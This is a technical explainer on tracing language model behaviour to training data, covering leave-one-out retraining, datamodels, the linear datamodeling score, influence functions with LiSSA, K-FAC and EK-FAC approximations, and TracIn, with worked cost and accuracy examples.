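# Tracing language model behaviour to training data: influence functions, TracIn and cheaper methods

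## What does it mean for a training example to cause a model's behaviour?

Training data attribution scores the examples in a model's training data by how much each one contributed to something the model does. The behaviour being explained, called the query, can be one sentence of output, the model's error on a test question, or a habit such as flattering the user. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to credit (single words, documents, groups of documents or entire datasets), and which measure of influence to use. People use the results to select better training data, trace a claim to its source, defend against poisoned data and work out what a contributor's data is worth.

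The idea is older than neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to early work on linear regression, where a single outlier can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. The same question is much harder to answer for language models, partly because of how they learn.

### Training, step by step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text.

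Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of B examples and computes a gradient for each one, that is, a list of numbers saying how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that example. It then moves the parameters a little way against the average gradient:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ(t)), summed over the examples z in the batch

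Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An example can influence the finished model only through steps like this one. But each step changes the parameters that later steps start from, so an example seen early also affects every step after it.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on a huge general corpus produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning then trains that model on a much smaller set, such as questions paired with good answers. Changing every parameter takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. The product of these two matrices acts as a correction to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 correction, this means training about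 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million.

A further stage trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. DPO measures both probabilities relative to those from a copy of the model frozen before this stage. Each training example is a comparison between two answers, so removing an example removes the whole comparison.

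As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of internal values called activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ from text to text. Several of the cheaper attribution methods use them.

### Leaving one example out

The most direct way to find out what an example did is to train the model again without it. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z on a query q is

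effect(z, q) = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training on everything

A positive value means that removing z raises the loss on q, so z supported the output. If the query is a habit rather than a text, any number that measures the habit can replace the loss. The definition applies to any kind of model, and a layperson can understand it.

Scoring n examples by leave-one-out retraining takes n + 1 complete trainings, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. With a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and a ten-minute run, one machine would need 69 days. A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, and a single run on it is already a major expense. Influence functions, the classical attribution method, avoid this retraining by estimating the leave-one-out effect from one trained model.

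### A source, a cause or a group

Someone who asks where a model got an answer may want a passage that states the same content, to check the claim or credit the author. Or they may want an example whose removal would change the output, which is often a different document.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) describes a case where, contrary to intuition, a training example identical to the query may not be the most influential one. Suppose a classifier gets that example right. If the example sits among many similar points, removing it may barely move the boundary between the classes, while removing some other point can greatly shift both the boundary and the prediction.

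Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found something similar in small language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on a corpus, then trained again after removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. They scored the models on facts whose two halves appeared together at least ten times in the full corpus. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, from 18.8%, for a model trained on openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, for one trained on Wikipedia. The models could therefore still answer most of what they had answered before, which may be partly because the filter missed unusual spellings and aliases. They also got some facts right only after filtering. For example, a model could answer "Prague" for the Czech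 Republic once "Warsaw" was no longer a competing answer. Filtering had a larger effect on grammar. Removing sentences that used words like "anymore" under negation reduced accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

Finally, the user may want to explain a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. No passage in the corpus contains the instruction "flatter the user", and perhaps no single example matters much. The user needs to find a group of examples that together produce the trait, and a group's effect is not the sum of its members' individual effects.

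### A thousand copies

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,010 sentences answering one question, of which 1,000 are identical copies giving answer A and ten give answer B. If the model learns to give each answer as often as it appears in the data, as it would if training minimised the loss on this question alone, it gives A with probability 1000/1010, or 99.01%.

Deleting one copy lowers the probability of A to 999/1009, a drop of about 0.001 percentage points. Each of the thousand copies has this same negligible leave-one-out effect, and together the effects add up to roughly one percentage point. But deleting all thousand copies lowers the probability from 99% to zero. The copies produced the answer as a group, which a list of leave-one-out effects would not show.

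This is an instance of a general result. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that in linear regression, removing all c copies of a point has an effect

c · (1 − h) / (1 − c·h)

times as large as removing one. The quantity h, the leverage, measures how strongly a point pulls the fit towards itself. The frequency model above is the simplest possible regression, with h = 1/1010 for every sentence, and the formula gives a ratio of 100,900. The ratio always exceeds c, and it grows without limit as the copies come to dominate the fit. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and suggest that it extends to clusters of examples that are merely similar.

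They also describe the reverse, cancellation, where removing two examples has less effect than removing one of them. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) reports this in experiments with decision trees, where deleting the two examples with the highest leave-one-out effects changed the test loss less, on average, than deleting the top one alone. So even exact individual effects can be a poor guide to which set of examples to remove.

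The Shapley value, a definition from cooperative game theory, instead averages the effect of adding an example over every possible subset of the others, including subsets that contain few of its copies. Identical copies then receive equal credit that is no longer negligible. Computing it exactly can require training up to 2ⁿ models for n examples, more than leave-one-out requires.

### The same data, a different model

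Training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model. The seed is a number that determines the random parameter values training starts from and the random order in which it draws batches. If a model is retrained without some document and with a new seed, any change in its behaviour may come from the missing document or from the seed.

Detecting the effect of a single example can take many training runs. Suppose that results on the query vary between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 1, and that removing one example shifts the average by 0.1. For that shift to be two standard errors from zero, we need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. If removing a group of examples shifts the average by 2, two runs with the group and two without it are enough, which is a good reason to test groups.

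In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose to account for the randomness of training by treating a dataset as determining a probability distribution over models. Attribution then means predicting how that distribution changes when examples are removed. They argue that "leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", whereas earlier researchers had blamed attribution methods for predicting the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. To test this, they trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, retrained it with single examples removed, and compared the resulting outputs with the predicted ones. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose as they averaged each case over more random seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds.

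Given that result, the leave-one-out effect is still a meaningful concept, at least for a network of this size. But measuring it on a language model is still impractical, because it would take hundreds of runs per example. Sindlinger and colleagues could run only one seed, which they list as a limitation, so a drop of three or four points is weak evidence.

Removing training examples can also change how much a model's predictions vary across training runs, not just their average. In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it modestly but made the predictions vary far more. On the concrete data, they ranked random groups of examples by their effect on the average and again by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members, about the overlap expected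 by chance.

Which definition of "cause" to use depends on the purpose. Someone studying a training recipe wants the example's effect averaged over random seeds. That average may not suit someone investigating a model already in use, because it includes runs that never happened and they are asking about the one that produced the model.

### Datamodels: learning the effects by brute force

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses each retraining to get information about every example. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on a chosen query. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros marking which examples were present. Each example's attribution score is its fitted weight. The same models can be reused for any number of queries.

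They did this for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, by training 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the set and each taking 17 seconds. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' outputs averaged over repeated runs. In a harder test, they removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 images, which left training sets very different from random halves, and the correlation was still 0.96.

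A plain sum works surprisingly well, given the example of the thousand copies. A linear datamodel fitted to that example on random halves would predict that deleting all the copies causes a fall of about two percentage points, but the true fall is 99. Photographs in CIFAR-10 evidently don't often behave like that, though web text might, because it contains many duplicates. The method does not carry over directly to large language models because it requires a collection of trained models, and *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to choose training data, notes that producing this collection takes most of the compute. Datamodels are mostly useful as a reference for judging scores that take less compute.

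### Four ways to test an attribution

In a remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete the examples that a method ranks highest, train the model again, and check whether the behaviour weakens. Deleting any thousand examples changes a model, so the test needs a control in which models are retrained without an equal number of randomly chosen examples, over several seeds if possible. A clear gap between the two shows that the behaviour depended on the deleted set, but leaves open whether every example in the set mattered and whether a cruder method would have found an equally good set. A null result is harder to interpret. The method may have failed, or it may have found only 500 of a thousand copies of the relevant example, leaving enough to produce the behaviour.

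Ilyas and colleagues used such deletions to test how fragile predictions are. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing roughly 200 to 250 well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier wrong. When they changed labels instead of deleting images, 35 changes were enough. The two figures measure different things, because deletion shows that the original examples were needed, whereas a false label also pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

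**The linear datamodeling score (LDS).** Park and colleagues proposed this score in 2023, and *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) sets out its logic. Draw m random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. For every subset, predict the output on the query by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs:

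LDS = Spearman correlation, over subsets S₁ … Sₘ, of (actual output after training on Sⱼ) with (sum of scores in Sⱼ)

A value of 1 means the scores rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means they give no information about the order. *Efficient Ensembles* and *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, both use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the training data.

Unlike deleting a few top-ranked examples, the LDS tests scores across the whole dataset. But it measures only whether predicted effects are in the right order, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too large gets the same LDS as one whose predictions are the right size. It also predicts a subset's effect by adding up the scores of individual examples, so Hu and colleagues question its use where examples interact. In the case of the thousand copies, a random half of the dataset almost always contains close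 to 500 of them, so the model still gives answer A. Its output varies only slightly, depending mainly on how many of the ten sentences with a different answer remain. A method could therefore get a high LDS even if it couldn't predict the effect of removing all the copies.

Experimenters can test an attribution method by planting examples that teach the model something it would not otherwise do, such as giving a fixed reply to a nonsense word, and checking whether the method ranks them among the most influential. They know the right answer in advance, and can confirm that the planted examples caused the behaviour by training one more model without them. However, planted examples tend to be few, similar to each other and unlike the rest of the training data, so a method that finds them may still miss the sources of a trait to which many ordinary examples each contribute a little.

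**Fact retrieval** tests whether a method, given a fact as the query, ranks the passages that state it above the rest. It needs labels but no retraining, so it takes the least compute of these tests on a large model. A high score shows that the method finds passages stating the fact, but not that those passages caused the model's answer. The models that Sindlinger and colleagues retrained kept most of their facts after losing the sentences that would count as correct in this test.

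## Why are influence functions so expensive on a large language model?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect by calculating how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly less in training, then scaling that change up to a full deletion. For a large language model, the formula requires a matrix too large to store and a gradient for every training example.

### Deriving the formula

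Suppose training on n examples has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J(θ). If we give one example z a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n removes z. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) derive the effect of this change as follows.

At θ* the gradient of J is zero. With the extra weight, the minimum moves by some amount Δ, to a point where the gradient of the new objective is zero. If the move is small, the gradient of J at the new point is about H·Δ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. So

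H·Δ + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The loss on the query q then changes by the dot product of its own gradient with Δ. For a deletion, ε = −1/n, which gives

effect(z, q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive score means z supports the output. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to an example, so their scores have the opposite sign, as Sindlinger and colleagues note.

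The estimate can be very accurate. For example, a model with one parameter might be fitted to 100 data points with an average of 5, using half the squared error as the loss. The best parameter is then the average, 5, and the Hessian is 1. A data point at 9 has a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that deleting it lowers the parameter by 4/100, or 0.0400. The true drop, to the average of the other 99 points, is 4/99, or 0.0404.

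The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, reduces the weight of any direction in which the loss curves steeply. Without it, the formula would only compare two gradients. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and both gradients equal 1 in each direction, the steep direction adds 0.01 to the sum and the shallow one adds 1. Koh and Liang explain this as resistance from the rest of the training data. A single example can't move the parameters far in a steep direction because that would worsen the fit on many other examples.

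"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. The full formula identified many of those training 7s as harmful.

### From statistics to neural networks

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) traces influence functions to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. Over the following decade, statisticians used similar diagnostics on linear models, mostly with small datasets. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper with 24 data points and ten parameters, for which inverting the Hessian is trivial.

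Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning and checked it against actual retraining. On a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. On a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between them was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. For the network, they removed an image and continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again from scratch, which is an important difference.

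Scaling up from there took years. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), researchers had previously run influence functions only on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Where the cost comes from

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has an entry for every pair of parameters, about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ in all, which would fill 98 exabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang estimate that inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations. For this model, that is 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations, which would take about 11,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second.

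Nobody needs the whole inverse, however. The formula uses only the product v = H⁻¹∇ℓ(q), a list of numbers as long as one gradient. Once a program has v, it can score each training example by taking a dot product with that example's gradient. It can also multiply the Hessian by any vector, without ever forming the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Koh and Liang therefore find v by repeated multiplication. The solver they favoured, known as LiSSA, starts with r equal to the query's gradient g and repeats

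r ← g + (I − H)·r

where I is the identity matrix, using a fresh random sample of training data to estimate H at each step. In one dimension, with a curvature of 0.5 and g = 1, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the right answer of 2. If the curvature is 0.01, it takes about 460 repeats to get within 1% of the right answer, which is 100. Neural networks have many such flat directions, and Grosse and colleagues say that accurate results often take thousands of repeats, each costing at least as much as a gradient. The solver has to start again for every query.

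The training gradients also require a lot of memory and computation. Each one contains 7 billion numbers, or 14 GB at two bytes a number. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, which is nearly all the work of a training step. Scoring the entire corpus therefore takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, meaning one pass over all the data. By a common rule of thumb, this is six operations per parameter per token. For a trillion tokens, the total is 4.2 × 10²² operations, which would take a little over three years on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

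Storing the gradients for reuse only becomes attractive if each one is first compressed to far fewer numbers. Uncompressed gradients for a million examples would take up 14 petabytes, and Grosse and colleagues point out that loading gradients from disk is slower than computing them again. Reading one 14 GB gradient from a drive at 7 GB a second takes two seconds, while the chip just described takes about 0.05 seconds to recompute the gradient of a 512-token text.

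If the gradients are too large to store, each new query requires another pass over the corpus to recompute them. Fifty queries, run one at a time, would take as much compute as fifty epochs of training.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

A method for avoiding the full Hessian came from research on faster training. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which replaces each layer's curvature matrix with two much smaller matrices. K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a relative of the Hessian computed as if the model's outputs depended linearly on its parameters. For a language model, one can estimate this matrix by sampling next tokens from the model's predictions, computing the gradient for each sample, multiplying each gradient's entries in pairs, and averaging the products over the samples.

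For each token, a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix receives a vector a of 4,096 activations and multiplies it by the matrix. The backward pass then produces a vector g, also of 4,096 values, which measures how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is aᵢ·gⱼ. The layer's gradient for that token therefore has 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers determine all of them.

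K-FAC first ignores interactions between layers. If all 7 billion parameters were in layers of this size, there would be about 417 layers, each with its own curvature matrix of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Together these matrices have 1/417 as many entries as the full Hessian, which is still far too many.

Next, K-FAC treats the activations as statistically independent of the backward values. Each entry in the layer's curvature matrix is an average over tokens of aᵢ·aₖ·gⱼ·gₗ. Under independence, this equals the average of aᵢ·aₖ times the average of gⱼ·gₗ. The program therefore needs only two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, A for the activations and S for the backward values. The approximate curvature matrix contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S, and is called the Kronecker product of the two matrices.

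The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. To apply it to the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a matrix V, the program computes

S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

The program inverts A and S once per model. This takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, compared with 4.7 × 10²¹ for inverting the layer's full matrix.

Activations and backward values are not independent, though. For example, a layer with a single weight might have a² and g² both equal to 4 for half the tokens and both equal to 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the separate averages, 2 and 2, and gets 4.

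EK-FAC, which *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced, corrects this kind of error. It works in four steps:

1. Compute A and S as in K-FAC.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Pairing one eigenvector of A with one of S gives 16.8 million directions for the layer.
3. Go through the data again and measure the average squared gradient along each direction. K-FAC would have used the product of two eigenvalues instead. In the single-weight example, measuring gives the correct value of 8.
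4. To apply the inverse to a query gradient, rotate the gradient into these directions, divide each component by the measured curvature plus a small constant λ, and rotate back.

The constant λ, called damping, prevents division by values close to zero. Adding it to K-FAC breaks the Kronecker structure, as *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) explains. EK-FAC needs only one addition per direction to include it. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the storage compares as follows.

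| Curvature of one layer | Numbers to store | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 563 TB |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | 67 MB |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | 101 MB |

EK-FAC thus needs three times as much storage as the layer's own weights, and more if the layer isn't square. It also needs another pass over the fitting data. Sindlinger and colleagues left out the correction because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve attribution, although they worked with small models and compressed gradients.

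### Reaching 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They fitted the approximation once per model. Computing v for each query then took only a few matrix multiplications per layer. For the largest models, they split the matrices within each layer into blocks to save memory.

They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, as fixed. This may have reduced accuracy somewhat. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EK-FAC with a more exact solver on a model of about 1.6 million parameters. The agreement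 score was 0.612 with all layers and 0.523 with the MLP layers alone.

Once the Hessian was manageable, computing the training gradients took the most compute. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this work. One was to search the corpus by keyword, using a variant of BM25, a standard search score that is higher when the query and the document share rare words, and to compute gradients only for the 10,000 best matches. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier arithmetic, one chip would take about nine minutes to compute gradients for 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, instead of three years for the whole corpus.

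So keyword filtering was already part of the influence-function method. A training text that influenced the model but shares few words with the query never gets a score, a drawback Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. If two queries turn up different texts, the reason may be the keyword search rather than any difference in influence.

Their alternative, query batching, works because a training gradient does not depend on the query. If the program holds v for many queries in memory, it can compute each training gradient once, score it against all of them, and discard it. But each v is as large as the parameters it covers, so 100 queries on a 7-billion-parameter model could take 1.4 TB. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced each matrix in v with the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this stores 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 64-fold reduction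 that would bring the 100 queries down to about 22 GB. The scores were almost the same, and hundreds of queries could share one pass.

Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million unfiltered texts to find as many highly influential ones as they had found among the 10,000 keyword matches. Keyword search is therefore an efficient first step for those queries, at least for finding texts that the influence function ranks highly. They then scanned at least 10 million texts and reported that, in the larger models, the top-ranked texts tended to share the query's themes rather than its wording. By the six-operations rule, scanning 10 million texts with the 52-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 46 days on one chip.

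Other groups have since run the same calculation on smaller collections. *Usable XAI* (2024) applies EK-FAC to models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it searches a training set of only 5,183 scientific abstracts. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much compute even for models the size of GPT-2.

### What the damped estimate measures

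The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum, where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. But large neural networks usually have many equally good minima, joined by flat directions with zero curvature, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before it converges, to save money or avoid overfitting, and at that point the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides each part of it by the curvature in that direction, so a curvature of 0.0001 makes that part 10,000 times larger, and a curvature of −0.0001 also reverses its sign.

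The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which has no negative curvature, and to add the damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies the gradient along the flat direction by 99 instead of 10,000. This makes the calculation stable, but the result is no longer an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between the two into five parts:

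- Leave-one-out retraining starts from the initial parameters, while an influence function describes a small move away from the trained ones. In a network with many minima, the two can end in different places.
- Damping penalises any move away from the trained parameters, which retraining does not.
- If the model had not converged, further training would change it even with no example removed.
- The formula treats the response to removing an example as a straight line.
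- The solver finds v only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch on every model tested except the simplest linear ones. In a two-layer language model, stopping before convergence contributed the most.

They then defined a quantity that the damped estimate does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it is the set of parameters that minimises

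(1/n) · Σ D(outputs under θ, outputs under θˢ) − ε·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

with ε = 1/n for a deletion. The first term, a Bregman divergence, penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In other words, the PBRF describes how the finished model would change if someone made it slightly worse at z while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Leave-one-out retraining produces the model that would have existed if z had never been in the data.

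To compare them, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and each of three alternatives.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
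| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates agree strongly with the PBRF but are close to useless for predicting the results of retraining. The multilayer perceptron's correlation with retraining rises from −0.55 to 0.01 when it is computed on ranks instead of raw values, so the negative values don't necessarily mean that the estimates run opposite to the retraining results. Some of the poor match may also come from the noise in single retraining runs that Mlodozeniec and colleagues described.

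Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. The PBRF has become the standard reference for this family of methods, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. The straight-line assumption is least accurate for groups. Bae and colleagues found that its error rose sharply as they removed more data. Adding up influence estimates would therefore be very inaccurate for the thousand identical copies described earlier.

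Grosse and colleagues also used the PBRF to check EK-FAC. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. It also took far less time than LiSSA when there were several queries. They did not test whether the PBRF matches what training does to a language model, because retraining their models would have taken too much compute. They also expect the influence estimates to miss changes that require several layers to develop together, because the Gauss-Newton approximation treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters.

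## What does TracIn compute, and what does it leave out?

TracIn scores a training example by how much the training steps that used it lowered the loss on the query. It requires gradients, learning rates and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), but no Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), then at Google, introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TrackStar, a later method from Google DeepMind, has a similar name but is a different method.

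### From one step to a score

Suppose training uses one example at a time. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η·∇ℓ(z, θ). If the step is small, the change in the query's loss is close to the dot product of the query's gradient with this move, so

fall in the loss on q ≈ η · ∇ℓ(q, θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

If the query gradient is (2, 1) and a training example's gradient is (3, −1), their dot product is 5, so a training step on that example with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the query's loss by about 0.05. A training gradient of (−1, 1) gives a dot product of −1, so a step on that example raises the query's loss by about 0.01.

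TracIn adds up these changes over every step that used z. In the ideal version, which uses the actual changes in loss, the scores of all training examples add up to the fall in the query's loss during training. If the loss goes from 5 to 2, the scores sum to 3.

Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the actual fall in loss among the examples in a batch. But the estimate divides easily, because the step follows the average of the examples' gradients. Each example in a batch of B gets its own dot product divided by B:

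TracIn(z, q) = Σ (η/B) · ∇ℓ(q, θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ), summed over the steps that used z

Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a 240,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits. Across individual steps, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

Tracing every step requires the parameters at every step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 250,000 steps, and saving them all would fill 3.5 petabytes. The practical version, TracInCP, therefore uses only k checkpoints:

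TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ · ∇ℓ(q, θᵢ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ), summed over checkpoints i = 1 … k

The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It scores every example at every checkpoint, regardless of when training used that example. It can also score an example that was never in the training data, and one can read that score as the effect the example would have had if training had used it at those checkpoints.

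Because TracInCP ignores the order of the data, it has the advantage of always giving two identical examples the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that full tracing can give them scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on when each one appeared in training.

### What happens after the step

Each step also changes the parameters that later steps start from, and TracIn leaves this out. To see how much this can matter, suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1). Of two training examples, the steep one has the gradient (1, 0) and the flat one has the gradient (0, 1).

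TracIn gives the two examples equal scores because both dot products are 1. The influence function first divides by the curvature, so the steep example scores 1/10 = 0.1 and the flat one scores 1/0.1 = 10. These scores leave out the division by n, the number of examples.

This hundredfold difference comes from how long each example's effect on its parameter lasts. When the steep example moves the first parameter, training on the other data soon moves it back. Each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. With η = 0.05, this factor is 0.5 in the steep direction and 0.995 in the flat one. After ten steps, 0.1% of the steep example's displacement remains, compared with 95% of the flat example's.

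If every step uses all the data and these gradients stay constant, the part of an example's pushes that survives after T steps is, again before dividing by n,

η · [1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)ᵀ⁻¹] = (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h

As T grows, this approaches 1/h, which is the influence function's answer. TracIn counts every push at full size, which gives ηT.

| Steps | Surviving effect, steep example | Surviving effect, flat example | TracIn, either example | Influence function, steep and flat |
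|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5 | 0.1 and 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 50 | 0.1 and 10 |

After ten steps, TracIn's estimate for the flat example is nearly correct, while the influence function's is twenty times too large. After a thousand steps, the influence function is accurate for both examples, and TracIn's estimate for the steep one is 500 times too large. So leaving out the curvature causes less error in a short fine-tuning run than in a long one, at least along flat directions.

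Pruthi and colleagues don't regard the leave-one-out effect as the right target, partly because it is so small for examples that have copies. Suppose a model trained on the earlier corpus, with 1,000 copies of answer A and ten sentences giving answer B, starts out giving A half the time and ends at 99.01%. Its loss on A then falls by 0.68. Steps on the ten B sentences can only raise that loss, so the ideal TracIn scores of the copies must total at least 0.68, or an average of at least 0.00068 each. The leave-one-out effect of one copy on the same loss is about 0.00001, some 70 times smaller.

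TracIn therefore does count the copies' contribution. But it divides up a fall in loss that has already happened among training examples, rather than predicting what a model trained on other data would do. A high TracIn score is a reason to try removing an example, but only retraining can show whether the removal matters.

### What it costs

TracIn needs no curvature matrices or solver. This saves a lot of computation compared with LiSSA but only a little compared with EK-FAC, where the training gradients take most of the computation. TracIn also needs those gradients, at every checkpoint.

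For the 7-billion-parameter model and the trillion-token corpus, TracIn with six checkpoints would take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 20 years on the chip in the earlier calculation. The training gradients for an influence function would take a little over three years, because it uses only the final model. The six checkpoints take up just 84 GB. Both methods take far more computation than a keyword search such as BM25, which computes no gradients.

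Many users therefore keep only the last checkpoint, as Isonuma and Titov (2024) note in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. The resulting score, which they call GradDot, measures the similarity between two examples' gradients. Like an influence function, it needs one gradient per example, but it leaves out the curvature that influence functions use and the earlier checkpoints that TracIn uses.

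Another shortcut Pruthi and colleagues proposed is to use the gradients of only selected layers, often just the last. This may miss the relevant signal, since Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some attacks on training data show up only in a network's first layer.

Another shortcut uses the structure of a layer's gradient. Each entry is a product aᵢ·gⱼ of an activation and a backward value, so the dot product of two such gradients equals (a·a′)(g·g′), where the primes mark the second example. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The shortcut works best when each example produces one activation vector at the layer, as an image does at the last layer of a classifier. A text of 512 tokens has 512 vectors, so comparing two texts this way means comparing 262,144 pairs, which takes more work than a dot product of the two complete gradients.

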